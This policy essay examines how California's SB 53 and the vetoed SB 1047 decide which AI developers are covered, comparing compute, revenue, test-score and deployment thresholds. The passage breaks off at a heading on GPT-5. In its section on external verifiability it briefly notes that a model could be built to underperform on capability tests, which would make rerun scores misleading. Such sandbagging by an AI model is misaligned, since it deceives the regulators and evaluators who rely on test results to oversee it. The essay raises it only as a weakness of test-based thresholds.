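# Who frontier AI laws should cover: training compute, developer size, evaluated risk and deployment reach in California's SB 53

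## What a scoping threshold does, and why California had to choose one

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Covered companies must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the larger ones must also publish their protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Other companies have none of these duties, so the law needs a rule for deciding which companies it covers. Policy researchers call choosing this rule scoping. California settled on its rule after a year of argument, which began when Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, partly because of its scope.

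### Models, and the arithmetic that makes them

An AI model of the relevant kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training: they run the model over a mass of data and adjust the numbers a little at a time. Many older AI products, such as spam filters, do one job. A foundation model can do many. SB 53 defines it as a model that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for generality of output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The model beneath a chatbot that writes code, translates and answers medical questions is the familiar case. (European law uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.)

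"Frontier model" has two meanings, and the difference between them causes much of the difficulty over scope. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models of the day, and its examples for March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on training compute, a model can meet one but not the other.

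A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can represent both very large and very small values. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. It differs from FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second.

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one multiplication a second without rest, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. California's earlier bill defined a computing cluster as a networked set of machines with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, so a few weeks is a better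 guess. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind the best models grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer using 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would reach 10^26 in about twenty months.

### A quantity, a value and a consequence

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule. Officials compare a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and those who exceed it face more regulatory scrutiny. A scoping threshold is a rule of this kind that determines who falls under a legal duty.

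Many American laws use scoping thresholds. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the enterprise coverage threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and are exempt from its record-keeping duties. Banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets count as "systemically important" under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely. The labour threshold mainly spares small firms a burden, while the banking threshold directs a regulator's limited attention to the firms whose failure would do the most harm. A lawmaker can want either or both, and it helps to know which, because a number that serves one purpose well may serve the other badly.

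How exact a threshold has to be depends on the consequences of crossing it. A company that crosses one by accident loses little if it only has to publish a web page, but the same mistake is expensive if it brings outside audits and a ban on releasing some products.

Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons why thresholds are never exact. Most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a line at a single point. Lawmakers also have to choose something they can measure, even when nobody can fully measure the risk itself, so they use a proxy, or stand-in. Even quantities closely related to the danger are proxies. For example, a model's score on a test of cyberattack skills is only a sign of the harm someone might do with it.

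With the bank rule, regulators worry about a collapse that drags other firms down. Nobody can read that risk off a balance sheet in advance, so the rule uses total assets, which anybody can read. Suppose one bank has $260 billion in assets, nearly all of it in home loans to reliable borrowers, and another has $240 billion and borrows overnight from dozens of other banks to speculate in property. The rule covers the first bank but not the second, although the second is more dangerous. Covering those who pose little risk is called over-inclusion, and missing those who pose much is called under-inclusion.

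Lowering the line to $230 billion would catch the speculator, but it would also cover every dull bank between $230 billion and $250 billion. Raising it enough to release the dull bank would let more speculators escape. Reducing both errors at once takes a better quantity, such as the share of a bank's funding that it has to renew every night, but better quantities tend to be harder to measure and easier to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers keep a way to replace the metric as well as update the number, because AI changes quickly. The bank example gives another reason, since changing the number alone reduces one error only by increasing the other. The researchers also sort the available quantities into four families, from properties of the company to the reach of the model in use.

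### SB 1047 and its two conditions

California's first attempt was *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill would have placed heavy duties on the developers it covered. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

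Under SB 1047, a model counted as covered only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Bommasani and colleagues list the bill as an alternative to compute thresholds, saying it "used the monetary cost of training". That description is incomplete because it omits the bill's compute threshold, which was the same 10^26 operations used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

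The two conditions coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing costs more than that, every run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the money condition has no effect. If it costs less, the money condition decides which runs are covered. At 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, for instance, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the bill. The $100 million would also have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figure by regulation, but the definition kept the money condition. So if computing kept getting cheaper, the money condition could well have decided most cases. The working group's shorthand misstates the text, though it may be a fair guess at how the bill would have worked in later years.

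SB 1047 set a lower threshold for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model's weights by training it on more data. This threshold determined whether the original developer or the company that modified a model was responsible for the modified version. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. People who fine-tuned with less stayed outside the bill's definition of a developer, and the original developer's safety protocol had to address the risks of later modifications. The text before the California Legislature on July 3, 2024 had the same compute figure but not the cost condition, which lawmakers added later that summer.

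### What Newsom objected to

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) treated the threshold as a key question of the debate, asking whether the state should regulate by the cost and number of computations behind a model or evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of either. He had two objections to the legislature's answer.

One of Newsom's objections was that SB 1047 would miss some dangerous models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. His message offers little evidence for this prediction and names no such model. The bill's text does support him on one point. The agency that was to reset the compute threshold could have lowered it as far as it liked, but the $100 million cost condition would still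 have excluded cheaper models.

Newsom's objection concerned the size of models, but Michigan Public (2024) reported it as a warning that "smaller upstarts" could prove just as disruptive, which is a claim about companies. A large company can train a small model, and a young company with rich investors can train a very large one, so a rule that covers small models is different from a rule that covers small companies.

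His other objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment, takes part in critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He argued that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. This is mostly an objection that the bill covered too much, since a covered model that only summarised emails would have been subject to the full set of duties.

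The deployment objection is weaker for the harms SB 1047 listed. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision; and other harms of similar gravity. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and it hardly matters if the company sells the chatbot as an office assistant. The setting matters far more for harms the bill did not list, such as a wrongly refused loan or benefit claim, so to that extent Newsom was asking for a bill about different risks.

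His objections also require different remedies. The state would have to cover more models to catch dangerous small ones, but fewer models, or only some of their uses, to avoid burdening harmless uses. Adjusting a single compute figure could not do both, for the same reason that moving the $250 billion line cannot fix the bank rule.

Newsom accepted the case for a law. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he acknowledged that a California-only approach might be warranted. But he first wanted "an empirical trajectory analysis", an evidence-based study of what AI systems can do and how their abilities are likely to develop.

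### The working group

He commissioned that study on the day of the veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three people to help lead it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. Jennifer Tour Chayes is dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. They were to help the state develop workable guardrails for generative AI, focusing on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Their announced task did not include saying where a law's threshold should fall.

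The group took the name Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December 2024, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes promised a first draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report for the governor and legislature by summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The draft came out on March 18, 2025, and the final report on June 17, after more than 60 people and organisations had sent comments. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers.

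The report neither endorses nor opposes any bill, and its contributors wrote in their personal capacity. It offers eight principles, most of them about evidence, transparency and incident reporting. The eighth concerns thresholds. Legislators did not have to follow that advice, and they already had a new bill before them when the report appeared.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate gave it its final vote on August 29, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, three weeks before the working group finished. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, described the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations and proposed adding a revenue test to its compute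 test. The Assembly passed an amended version 59 to 7 on September 12, the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

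## The working group's four kinds of threshold and three practical tests

Bommasani and colleagues describe what a legislator could measure, how to choose among the options, and which practical problems get in the way, but they do not recommend a specific threshold. They start with the differences among AI developers and their models. Developers vary in staff, legal form, and how much money, data, computation and energy they use. They also release models differently. EleutherAI, a research group, let anyone download its Pythia model, OpenAI offered access to GPT-4 online, and Google did not release its Gopher model. A legislator could base a threshold on any of these differences, and Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds.

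### What a threshold can measure

A developer-level threshold measures a feature of the company, such as its head count or revenue. Existing examples are the $500,000 revenue line in American labour law and the $250 billion asset line for banks. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a head-count threshold could spare small companies that lack the people to comply. Their precedent is the federal rule on workplace injury records, which exempts companies with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain logs.

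That exemption is only partial. According to the rule's text on the legal reference site FindLaw, a company with ten or fewer employees at all times during the last calendar year is exempt from routine paperwork, but federal officials can still order it in writing to keep records. Every covered employer, however small, must report a death, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. SB 53 divides its duties between smaller and larger developers in a similar way.

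A cost-level threshold measures the computation, money, data or energy a developer used to build a model. Legislators worried about barriers to competition could use it to identify models that require a lot of capital. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run would cost about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price they call rather optimistic. At that price, a developer could have exceeded SB 1047's compute threshold while staying well below its $100 million cost condition.

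The working group's precedent for cost-level thresholds is a permit programme under the Clean Air Act. According to *Air Permits*, an explanatory page from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), new plants of 28 listed types, such as oil refineries and steam power stations, count as major if they emit, or could emit, 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. For all other new plants, the threshold is 250 tons.

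This is an odd precedent for a cost threshold, because pollution is much closer to the harm than to the price of the plant. The same rule contains a closer parallel. The current text in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, puts fossil-fuel steam plants on the 100-ton list only if they take in more than 250 million British thermal units of heat an hour. That limit measures the fuel going in, much as training compute measures the arithmetic going in. The words "could emit" are also useful, because they let officials decide whether a plant is covered before it is built, based on what its design would allow.

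A model-level threshold is based on how the finished model performs in tests. A legislator concerned about cyberattacks could use a benchmark, meaning a standardised test, of how well models find weaknesses in software. The precedent is the limit on lead in products for children aged 12 and under, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. Chemists agree on how to measure lead, but evaluators have no comparable agreement about hacking skill. The lead rule also restricts the product itself, whereas crossing one of the working group's thresholds only brings a developer more scrutiny.

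An impact-level threshold is based on the model's reach or the settings in which people use it. The European Union's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters as well as the amount. A model that helps a few dozen courts decide on bail may affect people more deeply than one that suggests recipes to millions.

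Rishi Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* (Stanford CRFM, 2023) set out an earlier version of this classification. The post separated properties of the regulated company from properties of what it makes, and divided the latter into the resources spent, the product itself and its effect on society. The last three kinds follow the order in which a model is built, tested and released, which explains much about which of them a law can use.

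### Matching the threshold to the aim

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators, by default, choose a threshold that matches the law's purpose. Legislators who want to encourage start-ups can exempt small businesses by head count or revenue. Those who want to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities can sort developers by how their models score on tests of those abilities. Those who want closer scrutiny of technology that could disrupt society on a large scale once people adopt it can use an impact-level threshold.

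Revenue, for example, is a sensible way to find companies that would struggle to pay a compliance officer, but it does a poor job of identifying models that could help someone attack a power grid. Partly for this reason, the working group warns against generic measures of company size.

The rule gives no clear answer when a law has two aims. If legislators want to find dangerous models and also protect young companies, test scores serve only the first aim and revenue only the second. Bommasani and colleagues endorse a 2024 comment by Alondra Nelson and others, who called a single threshold metric "inadequate for governance" because AI systems differ so much in the problems they pose. Legislators with two aims probably need two thresholds, and then have to decide whether a company must exceed one or both to be covered.

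Heim and Koessler break the design of a threshold into five questions: which risks the law should counter, which models could pose them, which metrics correspond to the features of those models, at what value the risk begins, and what the developer must then do. They argue that the developer's duties should depend on the quality of the metric. A crude proxy can be enough for a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, but a burdensome and definitive duty calls for a metric that tracks the risk more closely.

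The default rule alone would have a legislator look for the quantity closest to the harm. Heim and Koessler would also let the legislator start with a cruder quantity, as long as crossing the threshold has only minor consequences. This matters because often nobody can measure the closest quantities in time, or at all. Bommasani and colleagues add three practical tests for this problem.

### When the quantity becomes known

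Determination time is when anyone can first know the quantity that a threshold measures. A developer can estimate training compute before training, because it has to budget for the run. Test results are available only after the model is built, and downstream impact is known only after people have used it. Developers who know early that a law will cover them have time to prepare. More importantly, some duties make sense only before a certain point, and they are useless if the threshold determines coverage after that point.

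The working group uses training data as its example. Suppose a state wants widely used models to know as little as possible about making pathogens, and requires developers to screen the training data of any model with more than 5,000 business customers. A developer gathers its data in January, trains from March to May, and releases the model in July. Customer number 5,001 signs up the following February. The law now covers the model, but the model has already been trained on the data, so screening the files won't change it. The developer can withdraw the model or train a replacement, which by Heim and Koessler's figure would cost another $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations.

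A cautious developer would screen its data from the start, in case the model sold well. But then the customer threshold would no longer distinguish between developers, because every developer that hopes for success would have to act as if the law already covered it.

In a 2023 post, Bommasani proposes a buffer period before compliance for developers that cannot foresee their obligations. That works for a duty to publish a safety report, which a company can write late, but not for screening that was due in January. The state could apply the screening duty to the developer's next model instead, but the popular one would remain unscreened. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer would know in January roughly how many operations it had planned.

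### Whether people can agree on the measurement

Measurability covers how hard a quantity is to measure and how far people agree on the method. Training compute does well on the first point. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, which performs up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a cluster running at full speed.

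There is less agreement on how to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large main run, while a recital to the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). In 2024 Heim and Koessler could treat the dispute as minor because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training. A year later Bommasani and colleagues were more worried, and listed synthetic data among the practices that now require complex accounting.

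Disagreement over test results can decide who is covered. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can produce large differences in a model's answers, and that researchers use several competing benchmarks for the same ability. If a law covered any model scoring above 60 percent on a hacking test, one laboratory's phrasing might yield 55 and another's 66. Both laboratories could be honest and still disagree about whether the law applies, and a company with lawyers would contest being covered.

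### Whether outsiders can check

External verifiability is whether someone other than the developer can check the quantity. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of lacking it with New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results publicly and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

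The law's definition of coverage makes those numbers hard to interpret. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Two employers can therefore have different legal duties for identical software, depending on how they use its output. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

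When the students found no audit, they could not tell whether the employer used no such tool, had decided that its tool fell outside the law, or had broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because of it, researchers cannot count the employers that violate the law.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a warning that a policy may fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them. The study supports a slightly narrower claim, because Wright and colleagues could not show how many employers had wrongly excluded themselves, only that outsiders had no way to find out. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a customary warning line in American employment law. The ratio compares how often employers select people from different groups. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* relays the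 researchers' explanation that an audit showing bias could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing. But fair tools would also produce high ratios, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In January 2026, DLA Piper still described coverage as a "highly fact-specific analysis" and advised employers to work through it with counsel.

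Self-assessment alone is probably not to blame. Wright and colleagues point out that regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule applies to them. Taxpayers also assess themselves every year, and this mostly works because employers and banks report to the tax authority too, whereas New York had no equivalent second source.

AI developers could end up in the same position. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute and details of its data from the model's technical report, as Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* noted in 2023. Bommasani's post from that year quotes an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25, so if the estimate were too high by a little more than a factor of two, GPT-4 would fall below the threshold.

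### Scoring the four kinds

Bommasani and colleagues discuss these tests but do not grade the four kinds of threshold against them, and they do not apply the tests to developer-level thresholds at all. All the grades in the table are therefore inferred. The reasons beside the grades come from Bommasani and colleagues, except those marked with an asterisk, which are also inferred.

| Kind of threshold | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
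|---|---|---|---|
| Developer level (staff, revenue) | Early: last year's figures exist before training starts* | Good: companies already keep payrolls and accounts* | Mixed: listed companies publish accounts, private ones often do not* |
| Cost level (training compute) | Early: developers can estimate it before training | Good: fairly authoritative methods exist, though new techniques complicate the count | Mixed: outsiders may need to monitor the computing facilities |
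| Model level (test results) | Later: after development | Weak: evaluators have not settled which tests to trust | Fairly good: outsiders may be able to reproduce the results |
| Impact level (users, settings of use) | Latest: after release | Weak: developers may not know, especially when anyone can download the model | Weak: outsiders see even less of who uses a model than its developer does* |

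Developer-level thresholds do best overall on the three tests, even though the working group is wary of them, because the tests measure only practicality. A law that covered every company whose name began with a letter from A to M would pass all three. The tests help a legislator choose among quantities that are already relevant to the law's aim, so the legislator has to apply the default rule first.

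Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of eleven metrics conflicts with this table in two places. They rate the number of users as easy to measure, but Bommasani's 2023 post treats measurement as the main weakness of impact thresholds, because people often use a model through another company's product. Both can be right, because OpenAI can count the people who log in to ChatGPT, but counting everyone who relied on GPT-4 would have meant adding the users of the language-learning app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley, which both built on it.

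The other conflict is over whether test results or compute are easier to verify. The working group suggests that outsiders could reproduce test results, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler say capabilities are much harder to verify than compute. They reason that a company renting out computing power can see how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data, while a tester needs expertise and possibly access to sensitive details.

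How well outsiders can verify a threshold seems to depend on who is checking. A university researcher can rerun a published benchmark on a released model but can't see inside a data centre. A cloud provider is in the opposite position. Neither can do much to check a model that its developer trained on its own machines and has not yet released. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer could build a model to underperform on the tests, in which case an outsider who reran them would confirm a low score that is a poor guide to the danger. The model-level grade of "fairly good" is probably generous, at least until regulators or independent laboratories get regular access to models before release.

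### Changing the number and changing the measure

Tests may improve and the accounting of compute may get worse, so a threshold that is sensible one year can be a poor choice a few years later. The usual remedy is to adjust its value. Bommasani's 2023 post gives the example of American income tax brackets, which rise with consumer prices by formula. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 would have risen the same way. A formula is enough for tax brackets because income is still what Congress means to tax.

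The Clean Air Act shows how badly outdated a fixed threshold can become. Its thresholds of 100 and 250 tons were workable for the pollutants they first covered. When the same permit programme was about to cover greenhouse gases, EPA warned in its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* that those thresholds would greatly increase the number of permits, impose undue costs on small sources and overwhelm the permitting agencies. Tons were still a reasonable measure of greenhouse gas emissions, so a higher threshold could have solved the problem.

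Changing a threshold's value doesn't help once the quantity it measures stops tracking the risk. Suppose some developers discover how to build a model with dangerous hacking skills using a hundredth of the usual compute, while most developers carry on as before. Dividing the compute threshold by a hundred would cover the new models, but also many harmless ones. Legislators would do better to switch to a threshold based on test results, if evaluators agreed by then on how to run the tests.

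The working group therefore advises keeping a way to replace the metric, whichever one a law starts with. The EU's regulators already have some freedom to look beyond compute. If a statute lets an agency revise only the figure, the legislature must pass a new law to replace the metric.

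## Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Bommasani and colleagues observe that training compute is by far the most common metric in AI thresholds, and California's legislators put it in both SB 1047 and SB 53. Legislators use it as a stand-in for risk because it can be measured and because they expect models trained with more compute to be capable of more harm. Some steps in the reasoning behind that expectation have weakened since 2024.

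### Counting the operations

Developers can count training compute from the model or from the machines. Counting from the model takes two figures: the number of parameters, which is another word for weights, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that the model reads in training. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a little above SB 53's threshold.

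For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, training the same model takes only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute by a factor of eight.

Counting from the machines takes four figures:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

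Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days. They would perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed, 1.4 × 10^26 at 35 percent utilisation, and 9.7 × 10^25 at 25 percent, which is just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26. So an outsider who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, still might not know whether the run had crossed the threshold.

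Heim and Koessler prefer to count training compute from the model, but they don't think the exact method matters much, because training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20 percent difference between methods equals about seven weeks of growth. That difference is small for someone plotting a trend, but it matters to a company whose planned run comes to 0.95 × 10^26 operations by one method and 1.15 × 10^26 by the other, because only the second figure exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

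Outsiders often have neither set of figures. In that case, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the unknown model from its score. Its final estimate is the median across tests. To check the method, its researchers applied it to models of known compute that they had left out of the curve fitting. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.

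By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It rated its estimate "high-precision" for nine of them, and none of those came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### From arithmetic to danger

The argument for using training compute as a stand-in for risk has three premises: models trained with more compute make better predictions, models that make better predictions can do more, and models that can do more can also do more harm. If all three hold, the number of operations used in training is a clue to how much harm a model could do.

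The evidence that training compute tracks a model's abilities is strongest for prediction. Researchers measure a model's prediction error with a number called the loss, and they have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and loss. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to cut the loss by a similar proportion. But Heim and Koessler stress that these laws are observations about past models. The laws also cover only pre-training, not the further training that follows it.

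A model's abilities improve less regularly than its predictions. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. Ability can also seem to jump when a test gives no marks for nearly correct answers, because a small improvement in prediction can turn a nearly correct sum into a correct one. Legislators therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve where a dangerous skill will appear.

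The weakest step in using training compute to estimate risk is the one from capability to harm. Heim and Koessler argue that people can misuse a more capable model for worse things, and that more people will rely on it, which makes its failures more serious. But a more capable model also tends to make fewer mistakes and can be harder to trick. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger for risks of failure. Much of the danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals and power companies cope with an attack.

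Because none of these links is perfect, Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. Even strong links can produce a much weaker overall correlation. If the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.8, and each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute then accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has measured risk well enough to give a real figure.

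Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but it can still be worth using when better measures come too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments would rather base scrutiny on dangerous abilities, but often learn of those abilities only after a developer has trained or even released the model. He acknowledges that using compute instead assumes scaling laws will continue for the largest models, and that his proposals would be much less motivating if those laws failed.

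Belfield also gives an example of the large gaps across which compute has worked well as a stand-in for risk. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and is clearly the more dangerous of the two even without careful benchmarking. Differences in technique hardly matter across a gap that large, but they matter a great deal between models trained with 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which a threshold of 10^26 has to separate.

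### Three practical strengths

Bommasani and colleagues credit training compute with a strength on each of their three practical tests. It has fairly authoritative methods of measurement, it can be estimated before training, and whoever operates or monitors the computing facilities may be able to check it. The working group lists how well compute tracks risk as one of the measure's weaknesses.

The working group's report treats verification as both a difficulty and a possible strength of using training compute. It warns that outsiders may need to monitor a developer's machines, but it also lists checks by the people who run the facilities as a point in compute's favour. These points are compatible because few people other than those operators can check the count. A state that wants to verify compute therefore needs access to the operators or their records. Without it, the state is in much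 the same position as Epoch AI, which has firm figures for nine of 33 models.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model any less capable, but a developer that cuts training compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker and less dangerous model. This argument depends on nothing else changing, and most of the weaknesses the working group lists involve developers changing something else.

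### Images, video and biology

As of mid-2025, models for different kinds of data, such as text, images and video, used vastly different amounts of training compute, according to Epoch AI's survey. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 reported less than 10^23 operations, under a thousandth of SB 53's threshold. Recraft V3, an image model near the top of the leaderboards, probably took less than 10^25, and Epoch AI found no image model that had clearly taken more. Among video generators, Meta's Movie Gen took just under 10^25, while OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceeded it. Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models at that scale and found none.

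A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have left out the best image generators. That matters a lot for a law about fake photographs or sexual images of children, but little for one about cyberattacks on power grids. Biology is the harder case, because a specialised biological model is the kind of small but dangerous system Newsom warned about in his veto message.

Lowering the compute threshold for all models would be a poor fix because it would also cover many other models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a database of notable models that included 54 trained with more than 10^23 operations by the end of 2023. Legislators who want to cover image or biology models would do better to set a separate threshold for each type.

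### The same ability for fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, through better data, model designs and training methods. The working group warns that a compute threshold may therefore need very frequent updates.

Developers already differ widely in how much test performance they get from each training operation. When Epoch AI tested its backwards method, DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model from 2024, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 operations, although it had used only 1.0 × 10^24. The largest Llama 3 model, from Meta, scored like a model trained with 2.6 × 10^25 operations, although it had used 3.8 × 10^25. On those figures, DeepSeek got nearly seven times as much test performance per operation as Meta. The method is noisy, so the true ratio could be a good deal smaller, but a regulator could ignore the difference only if the ratio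 were much smaller.

Improvements made after pre-training widen the differences in capability between models trained with similar compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. With a 5-fold gain, a developer could match an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations using only 2 × 10^25. With a 20-fold gain, it would need only 5 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

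Abilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download, known as open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the open-weight model with the best cyberattack skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Some of this catching up may come from larger training runs, so the lag alone is weak evidence about efficiency. Open models that run on a personal computer are better evidence. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI judged that these models were only slightly behind the frontier, and that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available within a year.

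A model small enough to run on a good personal computer can fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Its developer would have to train it on about 28 times as much text to reach the threshold.

It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall in response. Heim and Koessler see rising efficiency as a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run can now produce an equally capable model. They also see reasons to raise it, since experience may show that models just above it pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies over it. The price of a given amount of computing on AI chips has halved about every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $70 million would cost about $35 million two years later. Arnold and Bernardo (2025)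 think a fixed threshold could easily end up covering large models that have proved harmless while missing small ones that have not. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, in the authors' own names.

### What the count leaves out after training ends

A model's training compute doesn't depend on how many people use the model or how its developer releases it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B each took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so no compute threshold could separate them. But OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own service, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Meta let people download Llama, and it can't do any of those things with a copy on someone else's computer.

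Heim and Koessler accept this objection and limit what the threshold is for. They argue that biased hiring decisions call mainly for rules on how people use AI in hiring, and that copyright and privacy rules should cover all models because those problems arise at every size. They conclude that most requirements in a complete body of AI law should not depend on training compute. This answers the objection for unfair hiring but not for a pathogen recipe, where what matters is whether the developer can still refuse the request.

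### GPT-5 and the move away from the main run

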